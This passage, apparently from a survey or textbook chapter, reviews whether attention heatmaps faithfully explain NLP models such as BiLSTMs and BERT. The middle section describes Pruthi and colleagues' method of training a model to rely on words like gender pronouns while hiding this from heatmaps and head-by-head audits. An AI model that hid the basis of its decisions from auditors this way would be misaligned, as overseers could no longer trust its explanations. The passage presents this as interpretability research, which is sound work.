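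Weights can also be good guides without highlighting important words. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out that a model could attend to the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The later layers could then get the answer from the position of the weight, whatever the words were. To show that something like this can happen, they trained models on film reviews but restricted attention to the first five words of each review and four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, added to each one. The network that computed the weights still received the whole text.

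In one version, the model put 68.0% of its attention on A in positive reviews and only 0.1% in negative ones, where B, C and D together received over 93%. A second classifier could do very well with these weights, but a heatmap of them would explain nothing. Bai and colleagues built this experiment to encourage such a shortcut, so it doesn't show that the BiLSTM's weights worked this way. But the BiLSTM did compute its weights after reading the context, so it could, for instance, give "good" less weight after "not". Some of the simple classifier's improvement may come from such information.

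The guide test is therefore good evidence that training gives attention weights a meaningful relation to the task, but weak evidence of faithfulness. At most, it makes faithfulness more likely in a model that is already accurate, since such a model must be using some informative words.

The four researchers later found a way to use attention without settling whether it explains a model's predictions. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) used attention weights or gradients from one model to select a small part of each text, then trained a separate classifier on that part alone. The selected text is a faithful explanation in the sense that the second classifier received no other text. The first model's scores need not be faithful, as long as they pick out useful words, which is what the guide test measures. The second classifier can still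 combine the selected words in ways nobody understands, and the selection remains unexplained.

### Which premises survive?

Both sides accept that attention agrees only weakly with other importance measures in BiLSTMs, so that finding stands. Wiegreffe and Pinter also did not challenge the premise that faithful weights must agree with those measures. However, Bibal and colleagues note that a later comparison by Neely and colleagues counts against this premise, which both sides had shared.

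"Attention is not not Explanation" supports a weaker form of the finding that very different weights can give nearly the same prediction. Adversarial models can consistently produce such weights for all four of the tasks tested, so the finding doesn't depend on weights that only a search could produce. But the weights can't diverge as much as Jain and Wallace reported, and it is hard to make them diverge in the diabetes cases.

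Whether a faithful explanation must rule out such alternatives depends on what "explanation" means. If it means a plausible account of a decision, it need not rule them out, because several plausible accounts can coexist. Human judges would then have to decide whether heatmaps qualify, and neither pair of researchers consulted any. If it means an account of how the model links inputs to outputs, Wiegreffe and Pinter call the requirement "well-defined". They even say that when a model can produce diverse weights for the same prediction, analysing attention does not reveal how it links the two. Jain and Wallace allowed for a middle position, in which one sufficient reason is enough, but this works only if the model really used that reason. Neither paper shows how to check that from the weights.

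On the stricter meaning of explanation, the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. The joint paper calls it misleading to present heatmaps of attention over the original words as explanations when the encoder has mixed information between those words. In 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in these recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the dataset and the model. The 2019 experiments do not establish the general claim that attention is not explanation, but they also do not justify treating any particular heatmap as an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* adds that, as of 2024, neither side had definitive theoretical support because both relied mainly on experiments.

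## Does the answer depend on the task, the model or the training?

The 2019 dispute mostly concerned BiLSTMs with a single attention layer. Researchers later varied the task, the encoder and the training, and found that all three affect how much the attention weights matter to the output.

### Tasks that need attention

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, compared classifiers that read one text, models that read two texts, and translation models. They gave every word the same attention weight, either from the start of training or only afterwards, and also shuffled the attention weights of trained models. The table gives each unaltered model's score and the change in points after each alteration. Scores are BLEU for translation and percent accuracy for the other tasks.

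| Task | Ordinary score | Equal weights from the start | Equal weights after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Business or world news | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Natural language inference | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation of image captions | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

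The classifiers worked almost as well without learned weights, while the other models depended on them. Vashishth and colleagues explain this by comparing attention over a single text to a gate, a component that scales each vector according to that vector's content. They infer that the weights in such tasks don't reflect the reasons for a prediction. That doesn't follow, because a gate that let through only the word "waste" would reveal a lot about the prediction. The small drops in the table are better evidence for their conclusion.

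The large drop in natural language inference also has a simpler cause, which is that this model's classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states. The second sentence affects the output only through the attention weights, so with equal weights the classifier has no information about it. Accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three answers. A model that passed both sentences to the classifier directly might depend much less on its attention weights.

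Attention weights don't agree more closely with other importance measures on tasks that require them. Jain and Wallace found that the weights' correlation with gradients was about as low for natural language inference as for film reviews, and even lower for questions about CNN news articles.

Transformers are an exception to the pattern for single texts. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in more and more of BERT's layers, performance fell substantially even on a single-text task. BERT therefore depends on its attention weights as a whole, but this experiment can't show whether a dark cell in one head's heatmap mattered.

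They also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, people said they were for 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of questions on short artificial stories. With shuffled weights, the film classifier was still right 84% of the time, but the question-answering model was right only 24% of the time. So the film heatmaps looked sensible even though the classifier mostly did not depend on those weights.

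### When the hidden states are alike

The encoder matters because similar hidden states give nearly the same output whatever the weights. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity by the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them, which they call conicity:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t .$$

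A conicity of 1 means all the vectors point the same way. Ordinary LSTMs had values from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 tasks, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. The heatmaps also often looked odd. On Yelp reviews, for example, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. A hidden state at a full stop can summarize the whole sentence, so it may be sensible for the model to attend to it, but a reader then learns very little from the heatmap.

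Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making an LSTM's hidden states less alike. The "diversity" LSTM adds conicity, a measure of how similar the states are, to the training loss. The "orthogonal" LSTM removes from each new hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. Both made the output more sensitive to shuffling the attention weights, and fewer of the most heavily weighted states had to be removed before the decision changed. In the diversity model, punctuation in Yelp reviews received only 3.1% of the attention, and the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79. But in natural language inference, that correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

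Accuracy usually fell only slightly, but sometimes considerably. On the CNN questions, it fell from 63.1% to 58.2% with the diversity loss and to 54.3% with the orthogonal LSTM. On short film reviews, the diversity model scored 79.95%, slightly below the 80.05% of a model that processed each word separately, so leaving out the encoder would have been a simpler way to get interpretable weights. That would not have worked for the easiest artificial stories, where the model that processed words separately answered only 42% of the questions correctly and the diversity model answered them all.

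Fifteen computer science graduates preferred the diversity model's heatmaps in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the task, which shows that these heatmaps are more plausible. Conicity is only an indirect measure of whether the weights matter, because hidden states that are similar overall can still differ in the one direction that the output layer uses.

### Tying hidden states to their words

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) passed each word's hidden state through the output layer on its own to get the prediction the model would make if all the attention were on that word. In an ordinary BiLSTM, most words in an example sentence gave nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence.

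They suspected that training gives the encoder no reason to keep a hidden state close to its own word. One of their remedies adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the word's initial vector $e_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The next table compares the ordinary and the tied model. The last two columns show how strongly an average word, taken alone, supported the correct answer, with 0.5 as neutral.

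| Task | F1, ordinary | Loss from shuffling | F1, tied | Loss from shuffling | Average word, ordinary | Average word, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 0.712 | 0.586 |
| Full film reviews | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 0.625 | 0.533 |
| Business or world news | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 0.887 | 0.615 |
| Hockey or baseball | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 0.811 | 0.577 |
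| Chronic or acute anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 0.568 | 0.531 |

Tying made the predictions much more dependent on the weights and lowered F1 by little more than a point at most. Simply attaching the word's vector to the hidden state usually had little effect, probably because the output layer could still use the rest of the hidden state. The tied hidden states also kept more information about their own words. That makes it more reasonable to read a weight as about the word, but a state that keeps information about its own word can also contain information about other words. Tutek and Šnajder say the method is by no means foolproof.

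A preliminary experiment suggests that attention weights matter less in deeper models. Shuffling the weights on full film reviews lowered an ordinary model's score by 13.4 points with one recurrent layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. More layers give the encoder more opportunity to spread information before attention is applied.

### The attention function and its training

How informative attention weights are depends partly on how the model computes the scores behind them. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) grouped hidden states by their attention rank within each text, with all the top-ranked states in one group, all the second-ranked states in the next, and so on. They then estimated the mutual information between each group and the model's output, which measures how much information the group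 carried about that output. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that groups with more attention always carried more information.

The correlation averaged 0.80 when a small neural network computed the scores and 0.45 when dot products did. The small network combined with a BiLSTM reached 0.92. This is good evidence that attention in such models tends to favour informative states. But each group pools a whole test set, so a high correlation doesn't show that any individual heatmap is reliable, and the test doesn't show how the hidden states relate to the words.

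Wen and colleagues also trained adversarial models using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and the correlation fell by less than 0.1. Two models can therefore make similar predictions with quite different attention weights while both give informative states more weight. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention may provide one of several possible explanations.

Even the starting values can determine what a heatmap looks like. With their software's default settings, Tutek and Šnajder found that dot-product attention always ended up with equal weights. It became selective only after they drew the initial query from a wider distribution.

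Training can also make attention weights agree more closely with other measures of importance. In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) repeatedly shifted the attention scores in the direction that most increased the model's error and trained the model to predict correctly despite these shifts. The weights then correlated more strongly with gradients on all ten datasets.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

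Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, used training for the opposite purpose. They wanted a model that relied on certain words while its heatmap showed almost no weight on them. They listed these "impermissible" words in advance and added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_t\Big),$$

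where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of impermissible words and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 4.6 if these words receive 99% of the attention and 0.01 if they receive 1%. The ordinary loss still rewards correct answers, so the model does best if it uses the words without giving them weight. For BERT, one version penalizes the head that gives the words the most weight, in case an auditor checks the heads one by one.

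They tested the method on four classification tasks:

- telling surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, with words such as "she" and "Mr" impermissible
- identifying the gender of a person in a biography, where the labels came from the impermissible pronouns themselves
- judging the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, with the whole review impermissible
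- predicting admission to graduate school from reference letters, with the student's rank and percentile impermissible

In the table, "attention" is the percentage of attention weight on the impermissible words. For BERT, it is the percentage in the head that gives those words the most.

| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention | Penalized accuracy | Penalized attention |
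|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, no encoder | 93.8 | 96.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 1.3 |
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | < 0.01 |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.4 | < 0.001 |
| Gender, no encoder | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | < 0.000001 |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.8 | < 0.0001 |
| Sentiment, no encoder | 48.9 | 70.7 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 8.7 |
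| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.2 | < 0.001 |
| Letters, no encoder | 74.2 | 77.5 | 2.3 | 76.9 | 0.1 |
| Letters, BiLSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | < 0.01 |
| Letters, BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 | 28.9 | 75.9 | < 0.01 |

The gender task is the clearest case. Without pronouns, the BiLSTM was right 63.3% of the time. The penalized BiLSTM was always right, so it must have been using the pronouns, although its heatmap showed practically no weight on them. On sentiment, the method failed for the two smaller models, which lost much of their accuracy. On the letters, the penalized BiLSTM did no better than one that never received the ranks, so there is no sign that it was still using them.

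Pruthi and colleagues found that the BiLSTM's recurrent connections carry information about a pronoun to neighbouring words before attention is applied, so the information could reach the output through those words. When they set the pronouns' attention weights to exactly zero in the trained model, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly.

The model without an encoder has no such connections, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50%. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns. Attention multiplies a vector by its weight, so a vector ten times as long contributes the same amount with a tenth of the weight. In BERT, the researchers blocked attention between permissible and impermissible words so that information couldn't pass to neighbouring words, but they did not measure which route the information took instead.

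Models can also do translation-like tasks without producing the heatmap that people expect, even though attention is important for these tasks. In one task, a model had to write a sequence of symbols in reverse order. Normally it put 94.1% of its attention weight on the symbol it was about to copy. With the penalty, that fell to 0.01%, yet accuracy was 99.8%, compared with 84.1% for a model without attention. Depending on the random seed, the weight moved one or two positions away or went entirely to the first position. In English-to-German translation, a mild penalty cut the weight on the matching words from 20.6% to 7.0% but lowered BLEU only from 24.4 to 23.7.

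To test whether such heatmaps would mislead people, the researchers showed three graduate students biographies with the BiLSTM's predicted occupations and highlighted words. Each student saw 50 examples from each of three models. The students judged whether gender had influenced each prediction, then rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured the factors behind the prediction.

| Model | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust in the highlights |
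|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalized | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models were about 96% accurate, which they could achieve only by using gender. The adversary usually put all its weight on one uninformative word, and the students distrusted it. The penalized model still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", so its heatmaps were almost as convincing as the ordinary ones. Three people are a very small sample, and the 66% doesn't measure how accurate the students were, because nobody knew which individual predictions depended on gender, and removing the gender words lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy by only about three points.

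These models put little weight on the words they relied on because they were trained to. In the gender task, the ordinary models put most of their weight on the pronouns (in BERT, 80.8% on average across its heads), so their heatmaps would probably have led an auditor to the right words. The experiment shows that a model can rely on a word that gets a low weight, but it doesn't show that ordinary heatmaps usually mislead. An auditor can't tell from the heatmap alone whether the developer used such a penalty.

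### Should people use other methods?

Bastings and Filippova think much of this effort is misdirected. In their view, most people who use attention as an explanation are developers who want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Saliency methods exist for that purpose, and they usually cover the whole path from the input words to the output. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers validate attention against gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

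Saliency methods measure slightly different things. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's vector, while multiplying the gradient by that vector estimates how much the word contributed to the output. Occlusion methods remove the word and measure how the output changes, as the leave-one-out test did. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that a text with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. They also accept that some saliency methods are unreliable, and that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a narrow sense.

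Bibal and colleagues reply that models learn attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if these also served as explanations, and that the debate has led to better versions of attention. The first point is a reason to hope that attention weights explain what a model does, but it isn't evidence that they do. A better reply is that saliency methods disagree with one another, as Neely and colleagues found, so the advice to use saliency doesn't lead to a single answer. Basu and Chakraborty's 2026 results also depended on whether they deleted words or replaced them. Still, this disagreement is a reason to test a suspected word's effect directly, and it doesn't make attention weights more informative.

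*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* compares the methods mathematically, for a classifier with one attention layer. With a single head, the output is $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $s_t$ is the score that the final layer gives to the value vector of word $t$. The gradient with respect to that word's input vector is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \Big[ W_v^\top w + \frac{s_t - \bar s}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q \Big], \qquad \bar s = \sum_u \alpha_u s_u ,$$

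where $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, $w$ is the final layer, $q$ the query and $d$ its number of components. The first term in the brackets is the same for every word, so it makes the gradient proportional to attention. The second reflects how the output would change if the word attracted more attention, and it grows as the word's score departs from the average.

LIME is a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts, its score for a word is approximately

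$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\big(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha'_t s'_t\big),$$

where the primes mark the values for the placeholder in the same position. Unlike an attention weight, this score takes account of what the final layer does with the word.

In one film review, only attention ranked "popular" highest, and LIME marked "questionable" as negative. Invented numbers show how this can happen. If "popular" has an attention weight of 0.5 and a score of 0.2, it contributes their product, 0.1. If "questionable" has a weight of 0.3 and a score of −2, it contributes −0.6. A heatmap of the weights shows "popular" as darker, although "questionable" has six times the effect and counts against the film.

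This supports Bastings and Filippova for a very simple model with one layer and no residual connections or feed-forward networks. The close relation between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models. LIME also has a weakness here, because it gives a word a score near zero whenever the placeholder contributes the same amount as the word.

### How opinion divided

By 2022, Bibal and colleagues had sorted the replies to the two 2019 papers into several groups. Some researchers added evidence against attention or explained why it fails, others limited the failure to certain tasks, and others disputed the tests. The groups often didn't cite one another, and most experiments used only one or two tasks, so some of the apparent disagreement came from comparing different models. Few studies examined multi-head attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits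 of Attention-Based Intervention* extends the question to models that generate text, by redistributing 16–24% of the attention weight and checking whether the models' behaviour changes as predicted.

Researchers who tried to make attention weights better explanations also got conflicting results. One seemingly obvious improvement is to make the weights sparse, so that only a few words are highlighted. Bibal and colleagues cite 2021 work by Meister and colleagues in which sparsity generally weakened the relation between attention and other importance measures.

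The survey describes supervised attention, which trains the weights to match words that people have marked as important, as more promising. In several studies this improved both accuracy and people's acceptance of the explanations. However, like the penalty in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, it adds a term to the loss that moves the weights towards words people find acceptable. Unless someone also tests which words the model uses, a supervised heatmap may look better only because the weights were trained to match people's choices.

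## Why can a large attention weight carry little information?

An attention weight multiplies a vector, so its effect depends on that vector too. In Pruthi and colleagues' model without an encoder, the pronouns' vectors were so long that they could determine a prediction with almost no attention weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found that large weights in ordinary transformers often fall on short vectors, and so contribute little.

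Their analysis changes the order of the arithmetic without changing the result. A head normally adds up its weighted value vectors and then multiplies the sum by its output matrix $W_O$. It could just as well multiply each value vector by that matrix first:

$$W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O v_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $v_j$ is its value vector and $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector. The head's output is a sum with one term per position, and each term has length (or norm) $\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j) \rVert$. Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring a position's contribution by this length. A heatmap shows only $\alpha_{ij}$, so it is guaranteed to rank the contributions correctly only if the transformed value vectors all have the same length.

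The row for "dragged" in "The film dragged [SEP]" shows how much this can matter. The lengths in this table are invented, and the products use unrounded weights.

| | The | film | dragged | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Length of $f(x)$ | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Weight × length | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Share of the summed lengths | 15% | 50% | 23% | 11% |

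[SEP] has by far the darkest cell but contributes the least. "Film" has less than a quarter of [SEP]'s weight but contributes more than four times as much.

### How long are the vectors in BERT?

Real vectors usually differ less in length than these. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the base-sized BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia, averaging 122 tokens each. In an average head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

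The differences matter because they follow a pattern. The table shows the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its transformed value vector. A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger weight always goes with a shorter vector.

| Tokens | Correlation |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

At [SEP], the large weight and the short vector largely cancel. Special tokens and punctuation had very large weights in this data, but their contributions were generally small. Clark and colleagues had already suspected that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op" that lets a head add almost nothing. The weights alone could not confirm this, since a weight of 0.69 on a long vector would add a great deal.

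For other tokens, the correlation between weight and length is close to zero, so length doesn't systematically offset differences in weight. If one ordinary word has ten times the weight of another, it probably still contributes more, because lengths rarely differ that much. The heatmap is therefore most misleading about special tokens and punctuation, and least about large differences between ordinary words.

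Common words also have shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from the most common to the rarest and found that rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the average length of the transformed value vector, but only 0.06 with the average attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of words such as "the" mainly through their shorter vectors, which a heatmap doesn't show. Most of the variation in length arises inside the heads. The vectors entering a layer vary in length by only about 12%, but the value and output matrices stretch some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others.

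### Better word alignments from the same model

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a German-to-English translation transformer five times with different random seeds. They paired each English word with the German word that had the largest attention weight, or with the one that had the largest contribution, and compared these pairs with human alignments. The table gives the average error rate in percent.

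| | By weight | By contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer, paired with the word the model is producing | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Best layer, paired with the word the model has just read | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Average layer, paired with the word just read | 68.5 | 60.4 |

The contributions give better alignments than the attention weights in every row. One reason is that the model often puts a lot of weight on the token that marks the end of the sentence, but that token's transformed value vector is short, so it contributes little. At their best, the contributions also beat one widely used alignment program (28.4% error rate), but not another (21.0%). They also beat the saliency method of Ding, Xu and Koehn, whose 2019 comparison had favoured saliency over attention.

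The choice of English word to label each heatmap row affected the error more than the choice of measure. A translation model reads the English word it has just written to produce the next one. When it reads "a" and is about to write "student", its early layers attend to the German for "a" and its later layers to the German for "student". Labelling the rows of an early layer with the word just read, instead of the next word, cut the error of the plain weights from 47.7% to 29.8%. Some of the noise blamed on attention weights therefore came from the heatmap's labels.

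### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues describe the same division in terms of a head's four learned matrices, which work in pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{contribution of } j = \alpha_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j .$$

An attention head's query and key matrices (the query-key circuit) determine where it reads, and its value and output matrices (the output-value circuit) determine what it then writes. A heatmap shows only the result of the query-key circuit.

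Researchers can study the circuits separately by running a model once, recording all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with tiny models that have attention layers but no feed-forward networks. If the attention weights are frozen and normalization is ignored, the output of such a model is a linear function of the input tokens, so it splits exactly into separate contributions.

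In a one-layer model, the separation between where a head attends and what it writes can cause mistakes. Suppose that a head attends to an earlier "keep" both when the current word is "in" and when it is "at". It raises the probability of "mind" in the first case, to complete "keep in mind", and of "bay" in the second, to complete "keep at bay". But what the head writes depends only on the word it attends to, which is "keep" both times, so it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found mistakes of this kind. The heatmap would show a dark cell at "keep" in both cases, but not which words the head makes more likely.

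In one of these models, 10 of the 12 heads seemed mainly to copy, meaning that attending to a token made the model more likely to produce it. Some heads in other models may do the opposite, attending mostly to their own position and writing roughly the negative of what they read there, which would remove information from the residual stream. A dark cell on the diagonal could thus mean that a head is strengthening a word's information or erasing it. The length of the contribution doesn't distinguish these cases either, since a vector and its negative are equally long.

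In their displays, Elhage and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector. They found this more informative because heads sometimes attend to a default token when nothing matches their query, and the value vector there is small. Their version leaves out the output matrix, so it can differ somewhat from Kobayashi and colleagues' measure.

### Different weights, identical output

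Even a head's complete output may not reveal its attention weights. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that for long enough texts, different weights can give exactly the same output. An example with invented values and only two components per value vector is enough to show why.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
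| Value vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | |
| One set of weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Another set of weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The value vectors of tokens A and B add up to the same vector as those of C and D, so the head can move weight from one pair to the other without changing its output. The heatmap highlights A and B before the move and C and D after it.

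The general proof counts unknowns and equations. A row for a text of $n$ tokens has $n$ weights. If value vectors have $d_v$ components, keeping the output the same imposes at most $d_v$ conditions, and keeping the sum at 1 adds another. A change $\tilde\alpha$ in the weights goes unnoticed if

$$\sum_j \tilde\alpha_j f(x_j) = 0, \qquad \sum_j \tilde\alpha_j = 0, \qquad \alpha_j + \tilde\alpha_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j .$$

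At least $n - d_v - 1$ independent changes satisfy the two equations. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 128 tokens allows at least 63. The remaining condition is that no weight may become negative. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change meets it.

This result is stricter than Jain and Wallace's, whose substitute weights gave nearly the same prediction. Here the head's output is identical, so every later layer computes what it did before. But the proof doesn't show how different the weights can be. If a row has nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are already near zero and can't fall much, and the alternatives may look almost the same on a heatmap.

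Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of each row of attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call what is left "effective attention". In BERT, this removes the peak on [SEP] in the middle layers and the sharp peak on punctuation in the last few layers. This agrees with the results from vector lengths, probably because both methods discount weight on vectors close to zero.

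Effective attention has two drawbacks. Some of its weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative, "efficient" attention, whose weights remain a probability distribution. Effective attention also usually equals ordinary attention when a text has no more than 64 tokens. In "The film dragged [SEP]", effective attention would leave the weight on [SEP] at 0.69 even though the vector there is tiny. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure works on short texts too, and it can reduce a contribution by a little or a lot.

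### Could the head have produced the other weights?

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. The scores come from queries and keys, which also have 64 components in a standard head. The full grid of scores therefore has rank at most 64, meaning that at most 64 of its rows are linearly independent. An alternative set of weights might satisfy all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions but require a grid of scores that no queries and keys of that size could produce.

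To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews and sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative grids of attention weights that left the output unchanged. The head could not have produced any of these grids, because they all required scores of too high a rank. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected that the adversarial weights of 2019 did not come from a trained model.

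The experiment makes the proof less worrying but doesn't refute it. Bhardwaj and colleagues built their alternatives from random combinations, so a more careful search might find some that the head could produce, and they accept that the weights may still not be unique. Their objection also doesn't weaken the case for effective attention. If part of a row has no effect on the output, that remains true whether or not the head could have computed other weights.

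They also redesigned the layer so that each value vector has 512 components instead of 64. In practice, this made the weights unique for film reviews of up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy on ten classification tasks was generally as good as before or better. A unique weight can still carry little information. Even if the weight on [SEP] in the four-token example were the only one compatible with the head's output, [SEP] would still contribute the least.

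### When a long vector changes little

The length of a contribution can also mislead, because vectors that point in different directions can partly cancel. Suppose that in the example, the contributions from "The" and "dragged" both point exactly opposite to the one from "film". The three then add up to a vector of length 0.62 − 0.19 − 0.28 = 0.15, hardly longer than the 0.14 from [SEP]. "Film" still has half of the summed lengths, but the other two have cancelled most of its contribution. The shares in the table are therefore not shares of the head's output.

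Heads can also cancel each other's contributions. To measure a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues added up all the heads' contributions from each token, then measured the length of the sum. This accounts for cancellation between heads, but not between tokens.

Even a contribution that reaches the head's output intact may not affect the prediction. Elhage and colleagues note that each head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, so two heads can easily use separate parts and never interact. A long vector in a direction that no later layer reads has no effect on the prediction, while a short one in a direction that the output layer responds to strongly could determine it. The vector's length measures how much a position adds to the head's output, which the attention weight alone can't show, but it doesn't measure the effect on the prediction, which is what most readers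 of a heatmap want to know.

One remedy, a method called ALTI, compares each token's vector with the layer's combined output. Closer vectors score higher, so a long vector that points the other way gets a low score. Value zeroing measures a token's effect directly by replacing its value vector with zeros, keeping the attention weights unchanged, and checking how much the layer's output at another position changes. This captures cancellation within the layer, but the altered vectors may be unlike any that occurred in training.

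### Adding the residual connection and normalization

A head's effect also depends on how large its contribution is relative to what the position already contains. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extends the calculation to the whole attention part of a layer. In BERT, that includes the residual connection and then layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position.

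Normalization seems to prevent a clean split, because it depends on the whole sum. But for a sum of vectors $y_j$,

$$\mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j y_j\Big) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s} \odot \gamma + \beta ,$$

where $m(y_j)$ is the mean of the components of $y_j$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the components of the whole sum, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Each vector again has its own term, and the split is exact. It still doesn't predict what would happen without a given token, because removing the token would also change $s$.

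The researchers then measured how much of each position's new vector comes from other positions. They divided the length of the other positions' combined contribution by the sum of that length and the length of the position's own contribution. The table shows the average percentage for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base.

| Included in the calculation | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
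| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights, with the residual connection counted as half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weights, vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus layer normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Going by the attention weights alone, almost all of the information at a position comes from other positions. In the full calculation, less than a fifth does, and a heatmap of the results is almost a plain diagonal. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this could explain why disabling a head often does little harm, as Kovaleva and colleagues found.

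Individual values vary widely around the average, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT. In the middle and later layers, the average is higher for masked words (19% to 30%) than overall (15% to 20%), which makes sense because the model has to work out a masked word from its context. The figures also describe one layer at a time. Small additions in each of 12 layers can add up to a large change in a vector, and even one small addition may decide the prediction.

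### Do the extensions agree better with other measures?

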